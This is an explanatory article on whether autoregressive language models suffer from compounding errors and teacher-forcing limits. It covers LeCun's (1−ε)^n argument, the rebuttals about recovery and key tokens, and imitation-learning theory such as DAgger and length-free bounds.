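# Error compounding and teacher forcing as objections to autoregressive generation

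## How language models are trained and how they generate text

A language model is a computer program that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. It writes by adding one small unit of text at a time, rereading the lengthened text before each addition. This is called autoregressive generation. Baptista, Stuart and Tran note in *Large Language Models* (2026) that models of this kind have dominated for about half a decade. There are alternatives, such as diffusion language models, which work on a whole block of text at once.

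Critics of autoregressive generation raise two objections. The first is that small errors compound as the text grows, so long outputs almost always go wrong somewhere. The second is that the usual training method prevents models from learning certain tasks. People often confuse the two objections, and distinguishing them requires some definitions.

### Tokens and the chain rule

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers usually build the list of tokens by byte-pair encoding, originally a file compression method. The procedure starts from single characters, finds the most frequent adjacent pair, makes that pair a new token, and repeats. Baptista and colleagues give the example of the string "abcababc". The most common pair is "ab", so replacing it with a new symbol, d, gives "dcddc". The most common pair is now "dc", and replacing it with e gives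 "ede". The string has shrunk from eight symbols to three, while the vocabulary has grown from three symbols to five. On English text, the same procedure expands roughly a hundred distinct characters into a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens. Most common words are then single tokens, and several paragraphs take up hundreds of tokens.

At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Write *p* for the prompt and *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ for the tokens of the response. The chain rule, a basic identity of probability theory, turns these next-token probabilities into a probability for the whole response:

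P(*r* | *p*) = P(*r*₁ | *p*) × P(*r*₂ | *p*, *r*₁) × P(*r*₃ | *p*, *r*₁, *r*₂)

The vertical bar means "given". For a response of any length, P(*r* | *p*) is the product, over all positions *i*, of P(*r*ᵢ | *p*, *r*₍before *i*₎).

If the prompt is "358 + 247 =" and each digit of the answer, 605, is one token, a model might give 6 a probability of 0.90 as the first digit, 0 a probability of 0.95 after "6", and 5 a probability of 0.99 after "60". Its probability of answering 605 is then 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.85. The first digit is the hardest to predict because 3 + 2 is 5, and getting 6 requires working out the carries from the two columns to the right.

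Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) state in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that for any probability distribution over sequences, some next-token predictor reproduces it exactly, and that drawing tokens from that predictor one by one is equivalent to drawing whole sequences from the distribution. Planned or carefully structured writing can therefore, in principle, be generated one token at a time. The equivalence extends to the goal of training. Cao and Vempala (2025) point out in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that, ignoring limits on computation, making the next token as likely as possible amounts to making the whole document as likely as possible.

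However, the amount of computation required matters a great deal. Cao and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". To continue it correctly, a model has to factor the number, and computer scientists generally assume that factoring the product of two large random primes is intractable. A program that can choose its own order of work can easily produce such sentences by picking two primes, multiplying them, and printing the result. The right next-token probabilities exist, but for large enough numbers, an autoregressive model of a given size cannot compute them.

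The chain rule also doesn't guarantee that training will find a good predictor where a feasible one exists. Some evidence for this comes from changing the order of the tokens. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that any fixed order, such as left-to-right or right-to-left, gives the same theoretical perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text), provided that the model captures the probabilities accurately. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) compared real models that predict the next token with models that predict the previous one, and found a subtle difference in how well they learn natural language. The difference was consistent across languages, model sizes and training times. It shows that what a model learns depends on the order in which it processes the text, which the chain rule alone gives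 no reason to expect, but it doesn't prove that training fails seriously.

### One procedure for use, another for training

In use, the model generates text autoregressively. It receives the prompt and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software picks either the most probable token or a random one drawn according to those probabilities. The prompt plus that token becomes the next input, and the process repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end. In this basic form, the software never revises a token after picking it.

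In training, unlike in generation, the developer already has the correct text. At every position, the model receives the correct earlier tokens and predicts the next one. Its prediction affects its score but is not used as input for later predictions. This is called teacher forcing. The name comes from *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks* by Williams and Zipser (1989), who described replacing a network's actual output with the "teacher signal" in later computation and remarked that the technique was already in frequent use.

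For the addition problem, the inputs look like this if the model, once in use, misses the carry and opens with a 5:

| Digit to produce | Input in training | Correct digit | Input in use, after a wrong start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 358 + 247 = | 6 | 358 + 247 = |
| Second | 358 + 247 = 6 | 0 | 358 + 247 = 5 |
| Third | 358 + 247 = 60 | 5 | 358 + 247 = 50 |

The two input columns match only in the first row. The model is never given "358 + 247 = 5" during training, and no two digits added after the 5 would make the answer correct.

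Training maximises the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens. In the example, that sum is ln 0.90 + ln 0.95 + ln 0.99, or about −0.17, and it would be zero if the model gave each correct digit a probability of 1. Each term takes the correct earlier digits as given, so a model can get better at predicting the second and third digits while it still predicts the first one poorly.

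One reason to train this way is that an untrained network produces more or less random tokens, so a model that had to learn from its own output would spend its early training on nonsense. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared the two methods on a network that writes image captions. With teacher forcing, the network scored 28.8 on BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human-written captions. When it received only its own previous words during training, it scored 11.2.

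### Exposure bias

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called the difference between the two input columns exposure bias. During training the model is given only correct prefixes, but in use it has to continue prefixes it generated itself, which may contain mistakes. Bengio and colleagues similarly warned that an early mistake becomes part of the input and can put the model in a situation that never occurred in training, where there is no reason to expect good predictions and the model may well make another mistake.

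At each position, they randomly gave the model either the correct previous word or its own guess, using the guess more often as training went on. The caption score rose from 28.8 to 30.6. Some of that gain may have had little to do with exposure bias, since replacing correct words with random words instead of the model's guesses already raised the score to 29.2. Ranzato and colleagues also found a flaw in the method. Once the model's output departs from the training text, that text no longer supplies the right next word. Suppose the correct sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk". The training target for the fifth word is still "walk", so the model learns to write the word twice.

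Engineers who build robots and self-driving cars face the same difficulty, because they often train controllers by behaviour cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines this as ordinary supervised learning on an expert's recorded behaviour, in which the model learns to predict what the expert did from what the expert observed. Next-token training fits this definition, with the text so far as the situation, the next token as the action, and whoever wrote the training text as the expert. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) treats behaviour cloning as the equivalent of teacher forcing for sequences of decisions, and *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) classes next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour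 cloning. Text is simpler in one respect, because the next situation is just the old text with one token added, whereas a car's next situation also depends on the road and the traffic. The worry is the same in both. A car trained on a good driver's recordings may drift slightly toward the verge, reach a position that appears in none of the recordings, and drift further. Because next-token prediction is a form of behaviour cloning, any theorem about behaviour cloning in general also applies to language models.

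### Two different objections

The error-compounding objection is that a model may predict each token well when the preceding text is correct and still fail on long outputs, because the chance of making no errors shrinks with every token. In the formula that the computer scientist Yann LeCun has used to argue this, a model with an error rate of ε per token has a (1 − ε)ⁿ chance of generating *n* tokens without an error. At an error rate of 0.01, the chance of at least one wrong token in 200 is above 0.86.

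The teacher-forcing objection is that training may never produce a good predictor, because a model that always receives the correct earlier tokens can learn to rely on them instead of working out the answer from the question. The problem arises in lookahead tasks, where choosing an early token correctly requires first working out a later one, as with the 6 in 605.

LeCun's argument and Bachmann and Nagarajan's describe different failures. LeCun assumes a small error rate at each step, while Bachmann and Nagarajan dispute that training always produces one. They make the distinction precise with two hypothetical models that have to name the stops on a route to a given goal. The first model picks the first stop at random from the *d* available branches and then follows the path perfectly. It succeeds one time in *d* however long the route is, and every time if it is given the correct first stop,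 so its failures don't come from accumulated errors. The second model picks the correct next stop with a probability just below one at every step, including the first. It has learned the task, but it still fails on a long enough route.

Exposure bias is separate from error compounding, though writers often treat the two together. When a question has exactly one correct answer, the probability of getting the whole answer right is the product of the probabilities of getting each token right when all earlier tokens are correct. Teacher forcing trains the model under this same condition, so LeCun's formula holds for such questions even if exposure bias does no harm. Exposure bias affects whether the model recovers after its first wrong token, continues at its usual error rate, or gets steadily worse.

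The remedies differ as well. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a system which checks each step and backs up after a mistake could rescue a model whose errors merely compound, but they hold that it can't rescue a model that never learned the task. The second claim seems too strong. If a model guesses among five branches and a reliable checker can recognise the right route, the model will find it in five attempts on average. But guessing quickly becomes hopeless as the number of choices grows, since ten such choices in a row with a check only at the end give nearly ten million combinations to try.

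These objections matter most for AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a command line or a web browser and may work on one task for hours or days. An agent's earlier actions and notes, including its mistakes, stay in its input. If errors compound and nothing catches them, an agent needs roughly a tenth of the error rate to do a job ten times as long with the same chance of success. In that case, developers can focus on accuracy and checking. The teacher-forcing objection would matter mainly at the start of a job. An agent that has to settle the layout of a database before it writes the programs that will use it needs to look ahead. If its training never taught it to do that, it could spend days writing good programs for the wrong layout.

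## The argument that errors multiply with length

LeCun made the argument in March 2023, in slides for a debate at New York University on whether language models need sensory experience to understand meaning. His posts about the slides, which the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive language models always err") reproduces, rest on the picture of a tree. Every possible response to a prompt is a path through a tree that branches at each token. The correct responses form a much smaller tree inside it, as a slide that LeCun (2024) later showed at Harvard makes plain. In LeCun's formula for a response of *n* tokens, ε is the probability that any one token takes the response out of the smaller tree:

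P(correct) = (1 − ε)ⁿ

LeCun granted that training lowers ε, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model using people's ratings of its answers, may lower it further. But as long as ε is above zero, the probability of a correct response still falls exponentially with length. LeCun concluded that a solution would have to give up autoregressive generation and somehow keep the fluency. *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023) records a forecast from that May that autoregressive language models would have a very short shelf life, of about five years. In slides for a January lecture at the University of Washington, LeCun (2024) called these models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Slides for a September 2025 seminar repeated this verdict, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

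There are two reasons to expect that training will not bring ε to zero. First, the usual output layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, so software that draws tokens at random can always draw a bad one. Always taking the most probable token avoids this, but that token may itself be wrong. LeCun gave a second, broader reason in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*. He argued that developers can train a model on the kinds of question that make up perhaps 80% of what people ask, but the remaining questions are so varied that no training set covers them, and the model can fail badly on those.

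In the same interview LeCun called it "a very strong assumption" that errors at different tokens are independent. The argument can do without it. Let εᵢ be the probability that token *i* leaves the tree of correct answers, given that all the earlier tokens stayed inside. The chain rule then gives, exactly,

P(correct) = (1 − ε₁) × (1 − ε₂) × … × (1 − εₙ)

If every εᵢ is at least 0.001, for example, the product is at most 0.999ⁿ, so it goes to zero exponentially whether or not the errors are independent. This is the strongest form of the argument. It still leaves room to dispute whether the error rates stay above a fixed floor and what counts as leaving the tree.

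### What the formula predicts

With ε at 0.01, the chance of a flawless response is about 13% at 200 tokens and about 0.004% at 1,000.

It is often more useful to turn the formula round and ask how long a response can get before its chance of being flawless drops to some level *s*. Setting (1 − ε)ᴴ equal to *s* and taking logarithms of both sides gives the horizon length:

H = ln(*s*) / ln(1 − ε)

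Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive this under the assumptions that the accuracy of each step is constant and independent of the other steps, and that a single error ruins the task. Some values:

| Error rate per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 1 | fewer than 1 |
| 1% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
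| 0.1% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

For small error rates, the 50% horizon is close to 0.69/ε, so cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises it from 69 steps to 693. On a single-step test, the same improvement would look trivial, with accuracy rising from 99% to 99.9%. Sinha and colleagues also calculate the accuracy needed for a given horizon. For the horizon to double from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16, accuracy per step has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. The horizon therefore grows exponentially even as the gains in accuracy shrink.

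So the formula LeCun uses to argue that long outputs are hopeless also implies that small improvements in per-step accuracy can greatly increase the length a model can handle. It sets no maximum length for autoregressive models. It does rule out a model with a fixed error rate that is reliable at every length, but few practical jobs need that. Requiring high reliability still shortens the usable length sharply. In the table, a model that manages 693 steps half the time manages only about 10 steps 99% of the time.

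*Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026) suggests that the leading developers have got round the problem by using more data, more computing power and more training after the initial stage to push ε down until 1/ε exceeds the number of tokens that users need. (At exactly 1/ε tokens the formula gives a 37% chance of success, so a dependable system would need 1/ε to be well above that number.) The evidence is circumstantial. In 2022 a person had to supervise nearly every step a model took, whereas by 2026 runs of many steps were routine. A lower ε would explain this change, but so would a better ability to repair mistakes with ε unchanged, and the formula has no term for repair.

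### Error rates that change along the way

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions its assumptions that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that no error can be undone.

The error rate could well fall as a text grows. The opening of a report, for example, settles its subject, its format and the names of the people in it, which leaves less to get wrong later. Suppose the error rate is 10% at the first token and 10% divided by *i* at token *i*. The chance of a flawless text is then about 47% at 1,000 tokens and still about 24% at a million. It does approach zero, but too slowly to matter in practice. The rate could also rise, for instance because a long text is harder to keep track of, and then the constant-rate formula is too optimistic. Sinha and colleagues measured rates that rise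 over the course of a task, so dropping the constant-rate assumption won't necessarily make the models look more reliable.

Independence also fails because some questions are harder than others. If a model has an error rate of 0.1% per token on half the questions and 1.9% on the other half, its average is 1%. Over 200 tokens, it gets 82% of the easy questions and 2% of the hard ones entirely right, or 42% overall, while putting the 1% average into the formula gives 13%. At 1,000 tokens, the figures are 18% and 0.004%. The errors are concentrated in the hard questions, so many of the easy ones have none. Raising the average per-token accuracy over a mixed set of questions to the power *n* therefore underestimates how often long answers are entirely right. The formula still holds for a single question with its own steady error rate.

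### Errors that a model can undo

The argument's most important assumption is that an error is permanent. The software never revises a token, so any repair has to come from later text. A model might write that 358 + 247 is 595, then check the carries, find that the first digit should be 6, and finish with 605. The wrong number is still in the text, but the final answer is right. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* points out that a language model keeps no hidden state of mind from one token to the next and works out each token afresh from the text. An earlier mistake therefore affects later tokens only as part of that text, and the next sentence can contradict it.

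Miranda proposes a simple alternative to LeCun's formula, a chain with two states. At each step the model is either on track or off track. If it is on track, it goes off with probability ε. If it is off track, it gets back with probability *r*. Write *x* for the chance of being on track now. The chance one step later is

*x*(1 − ε) + (1 − *x*)*r*

In the long run this chance stops changing, when the expected flow off the track, *x*ε, equals the expected flow back, (1 − *x*)*r*. Solving for *x* gives *r*/(*r* + ε). With an error rate of 0.01 and a recovery rate of 0.2, that is 0.2/0.21, or about 95%. A model that starts on track settles at this level within about twenty steps, so its chance of being on track after 1,000 steps is still about 95%. Without recovery, this chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004.

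The recovery rate of 0.2 is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If the recovery rate is 0.01, the same as the error rate, the model is on track half the time in the long run. At 0.001, it is on track 9% of the time. The recovery rate in the chain also stays the same however long the model has been off track, which is doubtful if later work builds on the mistake. A programmer who misreads a specification can fix the mistake more easily after ten lines of code than after ten thousand. But with any constant recovery rate above zero, the probability of being on track levels off above zero instead of falling to zero.

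This result is consistent with LeCun's formula, which gives the probability that a run contains no errors at all, not the probability that it is right at the end. In the chain with recovery, the chance of making no errors in 1,000 steps is still about 0.00004. But a typical run contains only nine or ten errors, each lasting five steps on average, so it is very likely to be right at the end.

Which of the two probabilities matters depends on the job. Someone who orders a computer program wants the finished program to work, and doesn't mind if the model introduced bugs and then fixed them. But an agent that makes payments may be unable to recover money it sent to the wrong account. Many jobs involve both errors that can be fixed and errors that can't. For example, an agent can redraft an email as often as it likes, but only until it sends it.

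### What counts as leaving the tree

LeCun could reply by defining the tree of correct answers to include every partial response that could still be completed correctly. Leaving the tree is then irreversible by definition, and a response whose slips the model later corrects never left it. Under this definition, the argument doesn't assume that errors are permanent. But ε is then the rate of fatal tokens, those after which no continuation would be acceptable, and this may be far lower than the rate of wrong tokens.

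ε also depends on what the person asking will accept. If the answer to the sum must be three digits and nothing else, a response that starts with 5 can no longer be correct. If the model may show its working, the tree contains many responses that begin with a wrong digit and then correct it. ε therefore differs between the two tasks even if the model and its habits are the same. On this definition, a response might also be inside the tree while the model has very little chance of finishing it well. Almost any mistake can be followed by a correct continuation if the model is allowed to write "ignore all of the above" and start again, but whether the model actually does so can't be settled by definition.

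The formula is easiest to apply when exactly one response is acceptable, but most requests allow many. A letter of complaint, for example, can open in hundreds of ways. LeCun's picture shows a tree of correct answers rather than a single path, but it can also suggest that a model will easily stray from the tree because the tree is small. If the vocabulary has 10,000 tokens and 100 of them are acceptable at each point, only one in 10²⁰ ten-token sequences is acceptable throughout. A program that chose tokens uniformly at random would almost never produce one, but a language model can put nearly all its probability on these sequences, much as people write grammatical sentences all day although almost every string of letters is gibberish.

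A related statistical argument doesn't rely on the idea of an error. If a model's next-token probabilities differ even slightly from those of the human text it learned from, the differences add up. Suppose that, on text the model writes, its log probability per token is on average 0.01 higher than the human source's. After 1,000 tokens, a typical output is about 22,000 times more probable under the model than under the human source. This ratio grows exponentially with length, so long outputs do drift away from human writing in this sense. That makes them easier to recognise, but not necessarily wrong. A writer who uses "however" a little too often is easy to identify after enough pages, even if every sentence is true.

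### Few decisive tokens among many easy ones

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the constant error rate in a more specific way. They divide tokens into two kinds. Key tokens depend on distant context or on knowledge of the world: a factual claim, a logical connective, the choice of which person "she" refers to. The other tokens follow from grammar, common phrases and what the text has already established, and the model almost never gets them wrong. With *k* key tokens among *n*, the model becomes

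P(correct) ≈ (1 − ε_key)ᵏ × (1 − ε_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where ε_key and ε_non are the error rates on the two kinds of token. If ε_non is close to zero, nearly everything depends on how *k* grows with the length of the text. Arbuzov and colleagues describe three possibilities. If *k* grows like the logarithm of *n*, the chance of success falls as a power of the length, much more slowly than an exponential. If it grows like the square root of *n*, the fall is faster, though still slower than exponential. And if a task needs only a limited number of key decisions however long the text, the chance of success stops falling once the model has made them.

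The table gives the chance that a text is correct when the model gets 1% of key tokens wrong and all other tokens right. The first row uses LeCun's formula.

| Number of key tokens | Text of 100 tokens | Text of 10,000 tokens | Text of 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 37% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 9% of them | 91% | 0.01% | practically 0 |
| Square root of the length | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
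| Ten more for each tenfold increase in length | 82% | 67% | 55% |
| Always 50 | 61% | 61% | 61% |

In the main measurement that Arbuzov and colleagues cite, about 9% of tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context. Other work they cite puts the share of decisive tokens at 5% to 10%. If that share is fixed, *k* grows in proportion to *n*, as in the second row, and the decay is still exponential. The gentler curves require the share to shrink as texts get longer. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that it does, arguing that even a book-length argument depends on a bounded number of critical decisions. That is plausible for a book with one thesis, but less plausible for a telephone directory or a large program, in which every page adds new facts that can be wrong.

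Concentrating the errors on a few tokens doesn't help by itself either. If a model makes errors on 1% of all tokens, all of them among the key 9%, its error rate on key tokens is 11%. Over 200 tokens, 18 of them key, it has a 12% chance of producing a text without errors, slightly worse than the 13% from the original formula. The model in the second row of the table does so well at 100 tokens because it makes far fewer errors in total.

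Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness of their model, which is that it synthesizes other people's findings. Nobody has measured *k*, ε_key and ε_non together on a single benchmark, so the three kinds of decay are inferred from supporting evidence, not fitted to data. Some of that evidence is also indirect. One system they cite compresses the text a model has to read by 99% and loses less than 1.5% in accuracy, which they take as a sign that few tokens matter. But that result concerns how much of its input a model needs, not how many of the tokens it writes have to be right. A single digit in a column of accounts, for example, can be decisive without depending on anything far away in the text.

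The two-rate model does show that a single average error rate isn't enough to predict how success falls with length. The prediction also depends on where the errors occur and whether a longer task requires more decisions or only more words.

### LeCun's alternative

LeCun proposes judging whole answers instead of committing to one token after another. In the Fridman interview he described a network that takes a prompt and a candidate answer and produces a number, near zero if the answer is good and large if it is bad. Researchers call this an energy-based model. To answer a question, the system searches for the candidate with the lowest number. LeCun would have it search abstract representations of what the answer should convey, not strings of words. A simple autoregressive decoder would then turn the chosen representation into text. The system would still write one token at a time, but only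 after making the important decisions.

He also objects that an ordinary language model does the same amount of computation for every token, so a hard question with a short answer gets no more computation than an easy one. A search can run longer when the problem is harder. A chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, also adds computation, but LeCun dismissed it as a very inefficient workaround in the 2026 interview *AI for the Real World*.

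Miranda's *Why Energy-Based Models?* explains why judging whole sequences can take so much computation. To turn its scores into probabilities, an autoregressive model adds up one term for each token in the vocabulary at each step. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, ten steps require 100,000 terms. A model that gave probabilities to whole ten-token responses would need one term for each of the 10⁴⁰ possible responses. A system that only compares candidates can skip the sum, but it still has to find a good candidate. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun recalls the General Problem Solver, a 1950s program whose inventors thought that search plus a way of checking solutions would solve any problem. For most interesting problems, the search turned out to be intractable. Searching in an abstract space that leaves out most of the detail is meant to make the search manageable.

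For systems that act in the physical world, LeCun wants the abstract space to come from a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One part of the system turns an observation into a compact representation, and another predicts the next representation from the current one. Training pushes the system to drop whatever it can't predict. If someone lets go of a pen balanced on its tip, it will fall, but the direction is unpredictable, so a good representation keeps the fall and leaves out the direction. LeCun calls a model like this a world model if it also takes a proposed action as input. A planner can use it to try out a series of actions before carrying any out.

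This design can also compound errors. To plan ten actions ahead, the planner uses each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction, just as a language model feeds back its tokens, so an error in the third state carries over into the fourth. LeCun accepts that detailed predictions get less accurate the further ahead they reach, and he proposes a hierarchy in which higher levels predict further ahead in less detail. Someone travelling from New York to Paris plans to get to the airport and catch a plane, without planning each leg movement. In the formula, this lowers *n* and leaves ε unchanged. Ten steps at a 1% error rate succeed 90% of the time. The strategy is sensible, but autoregressive models can use it too, by writing an outline before the text. LeCun also said in the Fridman interview that nobody yet knew how to train a system to learn the right levels for itself.

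In *Learning Abstractions*, he says that a pure language model does no search, and that systems which generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best are no longer pure language models. He counts their method as search, though a very primitive kind. If so, the 2023 argument applies to a model that writes a single response with nothing to check it, and does not cover many of the systems that developers now build.

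### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, which is building world models. His reported remarks from 2026 rely much less on the formula. In an April lecture, covered in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he complained that almost no AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, and called acting without this ability bad and possibly dangerous. In July, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he acknowledged that language models can pass the bar exam and write code, but called them essentially useless on real signals such as industrial sensor data.

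At a press event in Seoul on October 12, LeCun said that predicting the next word works very well for predictable sequences such as code and mathematics, but that most information in the real world is far less predictable than language (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). He also noted that AI can prove mathematical theorems while robots struggle with household tasks that a ten-year-old can do without training (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*). A Korean report of the event quotes him as saying that current AI only replays knowledge that people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

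LeCun's exceptions for code and mathematics are surprising given his 2023 argument. Programs and proofs are long, and one wrong symbol can stop a program from running or make a proof invalid. If errors simply multiplied with length, these should be among the first tasks where autoregressive models fail. LeCun's explanation in *AI for the Real World* is that reasoning in code and mathematics consists more or less of manipulating symbols. That might explain a low ε, but it doesn't explain success at lengths where even a low ε would make an error likely.

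LeCun remarks in *Learning Abstractions* that a computer can run and check programs and proofs, so a system can find out which of its attempts were good. Developers can use the results in training, and a model given an error message can try again. The assumption that errors are permanent is therefore weakest in code and mathematics. A robot that drops a glass also gets clear feedback, but it can't take the action back. LeCun's present case against language models is mainly about acting in situations where actions can't be undone, and it doesn't depend on the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ.

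## What learning theory proves about errors and sequence length

LeCun's formula takes the error rate ε as given and assumes that one mistake ruins the response. Learning theorists have also studied how much damage a mistake does and how low training can push the error rate. They were mostly thinking of robots and cars, but their theorems about behaviour cloning also apply to next-token training. Depending on the assumptions, the damage grows with the square of the sequence length, in proportion to the length, or not at all.

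### What one slip can cost

In a classic result, Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the harm from a cloned controller's errors can grow quadratically with the length of the task. Suppose the task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the clone has an average error rate of ε in the situations that the expert's behaviour leads to, which are the only ones in the training data. The clone's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most εT². The chance of making a mistake somewhere is at most εT, and after a mistake the clone may find itself in situations the expert never visited, where it could incur the full cost at every remaining step. Since this can last for up to T steps, the expected extra cost is at most εT times T, or εT².

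Ross and Bagnell gave a three-state example in which the cost gets this high. In a driving version, the three states are a junction and two roads. The expert always turns onto the right road and stays there at zero cost. The clone takes the wrong road with probability εT. On the right road it drives perfectly, so its average error rate over the T steps is εT/T = ε. On the wrong road it has no recordings to follow, never turns back, and incurs a cost of 1 at every step. If ε is 0.001 and the task has 100 steps, the clone has a 10% chance of a wrong turn that costs 100, so the expected cost is 10. With 200 steps and the same ε, the expected cost is 40.

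The quadratic growth in that last comparison depends on holding the average error rate, ε, fixed while the task gets longer. For ε to stay at 0.001 when the road doubles in length, the clone's chance of a wrong turn has to rise from 10% to 20%, although a longer road doesn't make the junction harder. If the chance stays at 10%, ε falls to 0.0005 and the expected cost only doubles, to 20.

An example that is closer to text generation appears in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They credit it to Kääriäinen, who used teacher forcing to train a model that predicts each output from the previous one. If its error rate in training is ε, the expected number of mistakes in use is

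T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2

This formula applies even to a task as simple as tracking a light switch. Suppose a model reads a log of switch presses and writes after each entry whether the light is on or off. If it uses only the new entry and its own previous answer, one mistake makes every later answer wrong until a second mistake reverses the error. With a probability ε = 0.001 of a mistake at each entry, the model gives an average of 0.1 wrong answers over 100 entries when someone supplies the correct previous answer each time, and 4.7 when it relies on its own. Over 1,000 entries, the averages are 1 and 284. On very long logs, a model relying on its own answers is wrong about half the time, so the growth is quadratic only while T is small compared with 1/ε.

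A language model doesn't have to work this way. The whole log is still in its input, so it could count the presses again. The example describes a model that relies on its earlier output without checking it.

### Asking the expert for corrections

One remedy is to ask the expert what to do in the situations that the clone gets into but the expert never visited. Ross and Bagnell proposed two training methods of this kind in 2010. One trains a separate controller for each step of the task, in order, so that each learns from the situations its predecessors produce. This is impractical for long tasks, because a task with 10,000 steps needs 10,000 controllers.

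Ross and colleagues replaced these methods with a simpler one called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It begins like ordinary behaviour cloning, by training a controller on recordings of the expert. The controller then performs the task, and the expert labels every situation it reached with the action the expert would have taken. The developer adds these labelled situations to the existing data and trains a new controller on all of it. After several rounds, the developer keeps the controller that does best on a separate test. In early rounds the expert may sometimes take over, because a poor controller spends much of its time in situations that a better one would never reach.

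Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart, where the expert was a person, and on Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a near-optimal planning program. It outperformed earlier methods on both. They also applied it to optical character recognition, treated as a sequence of predictions, and got results competitive with the best at the time.

The theoretical gain depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. Let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can turn the car round within two steps, *u* is about 2. If the wrong road is a motorway with no exits, *u* is close to T. A controller with error rate ε in the situations it reaches itself has an expected extra cost of at most *u*εT.

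The bound comes from comparing runs in which the controller acts for a while and then hands over to the expert. Moving the handover one step later matters only if the two would act differently at that step, and then it adds at most *u* to the cost. Going from a run by the expert alone to a run by the controller alone takes T such moves. Each adds at most *u* times the chance of a disagreement at that step, and these chances average ε, so the total extra cost is at most *u*Tε. With ε at 0.001, T at 100 and *u* at 2, that is 0.2. With *u* at 100 it is 10, the same as the bound for ordinary cloning.

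DAgger comes within a constant of this bound if the number of rounds is roughly *u* times T. But the ε in its guarantee is the error rate of the best available controller on all the situations collected over the rounds. This may be higher than the error rate on the expert's own recordings, because the controller must cope with ditches and wrong turns as well as good driving.

The difficulty in applying DAgger to text is finding an expert to correct the model's output. An author's published text doesn't show how the author would have continued someone else's clumsy sentence. Bengio and colleagues' scheduled sampling still took its targets from the original sentence, so it amounts to DAgger without the corrections. A stronger language model can supply the missing continuations, as can a person at greater expense. For some tasks, a developer can instead reward the model for correct results,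 which requires no expert.

### A bound with no length in it

For more than a decade, these results suggested that plain cloning was at a disadvantage on long tasks. In 2024, Foster and colleagues overturned that view for models that can represent the expert's behaviour exactly.

Their theorem is about whole sequences. Write P for the distribution of sequences that the expert produces, and Q for the distribution that the trained model produces when it runs on its own output. The squared Hellinger distance between the two is the sum, over all possible sequences *x*, of

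(√P(*x*) − √Q(*x*))²

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no sequence in common. Let Π be the set of models that training can choose from, |Π| the number of models in it, and N the number of recorded sequences. If Π contains the expert, and training picks the model with the highest log probability on the data, then with probability at least 1 − δ

squared distance ≤ 2 · ln(|Π|/δ) / N

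The length T doesn't appear. For any way of scoring sequences from 0 to 1, such as whether a program runs or a proof is valid, the model's average score is below the expert's by at most the distance, which is the square root of the quantity above.

For example, a model with 1,000 parameters of 16 bits each has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 11,090. With ten million training sequences and δ at 0.01, the squared distance is at most 0.0022 and the distance at most 0.047. The model's average score is then within five percentage points of the expert's, whether the sequences are 100 or 100,000 tokens long.

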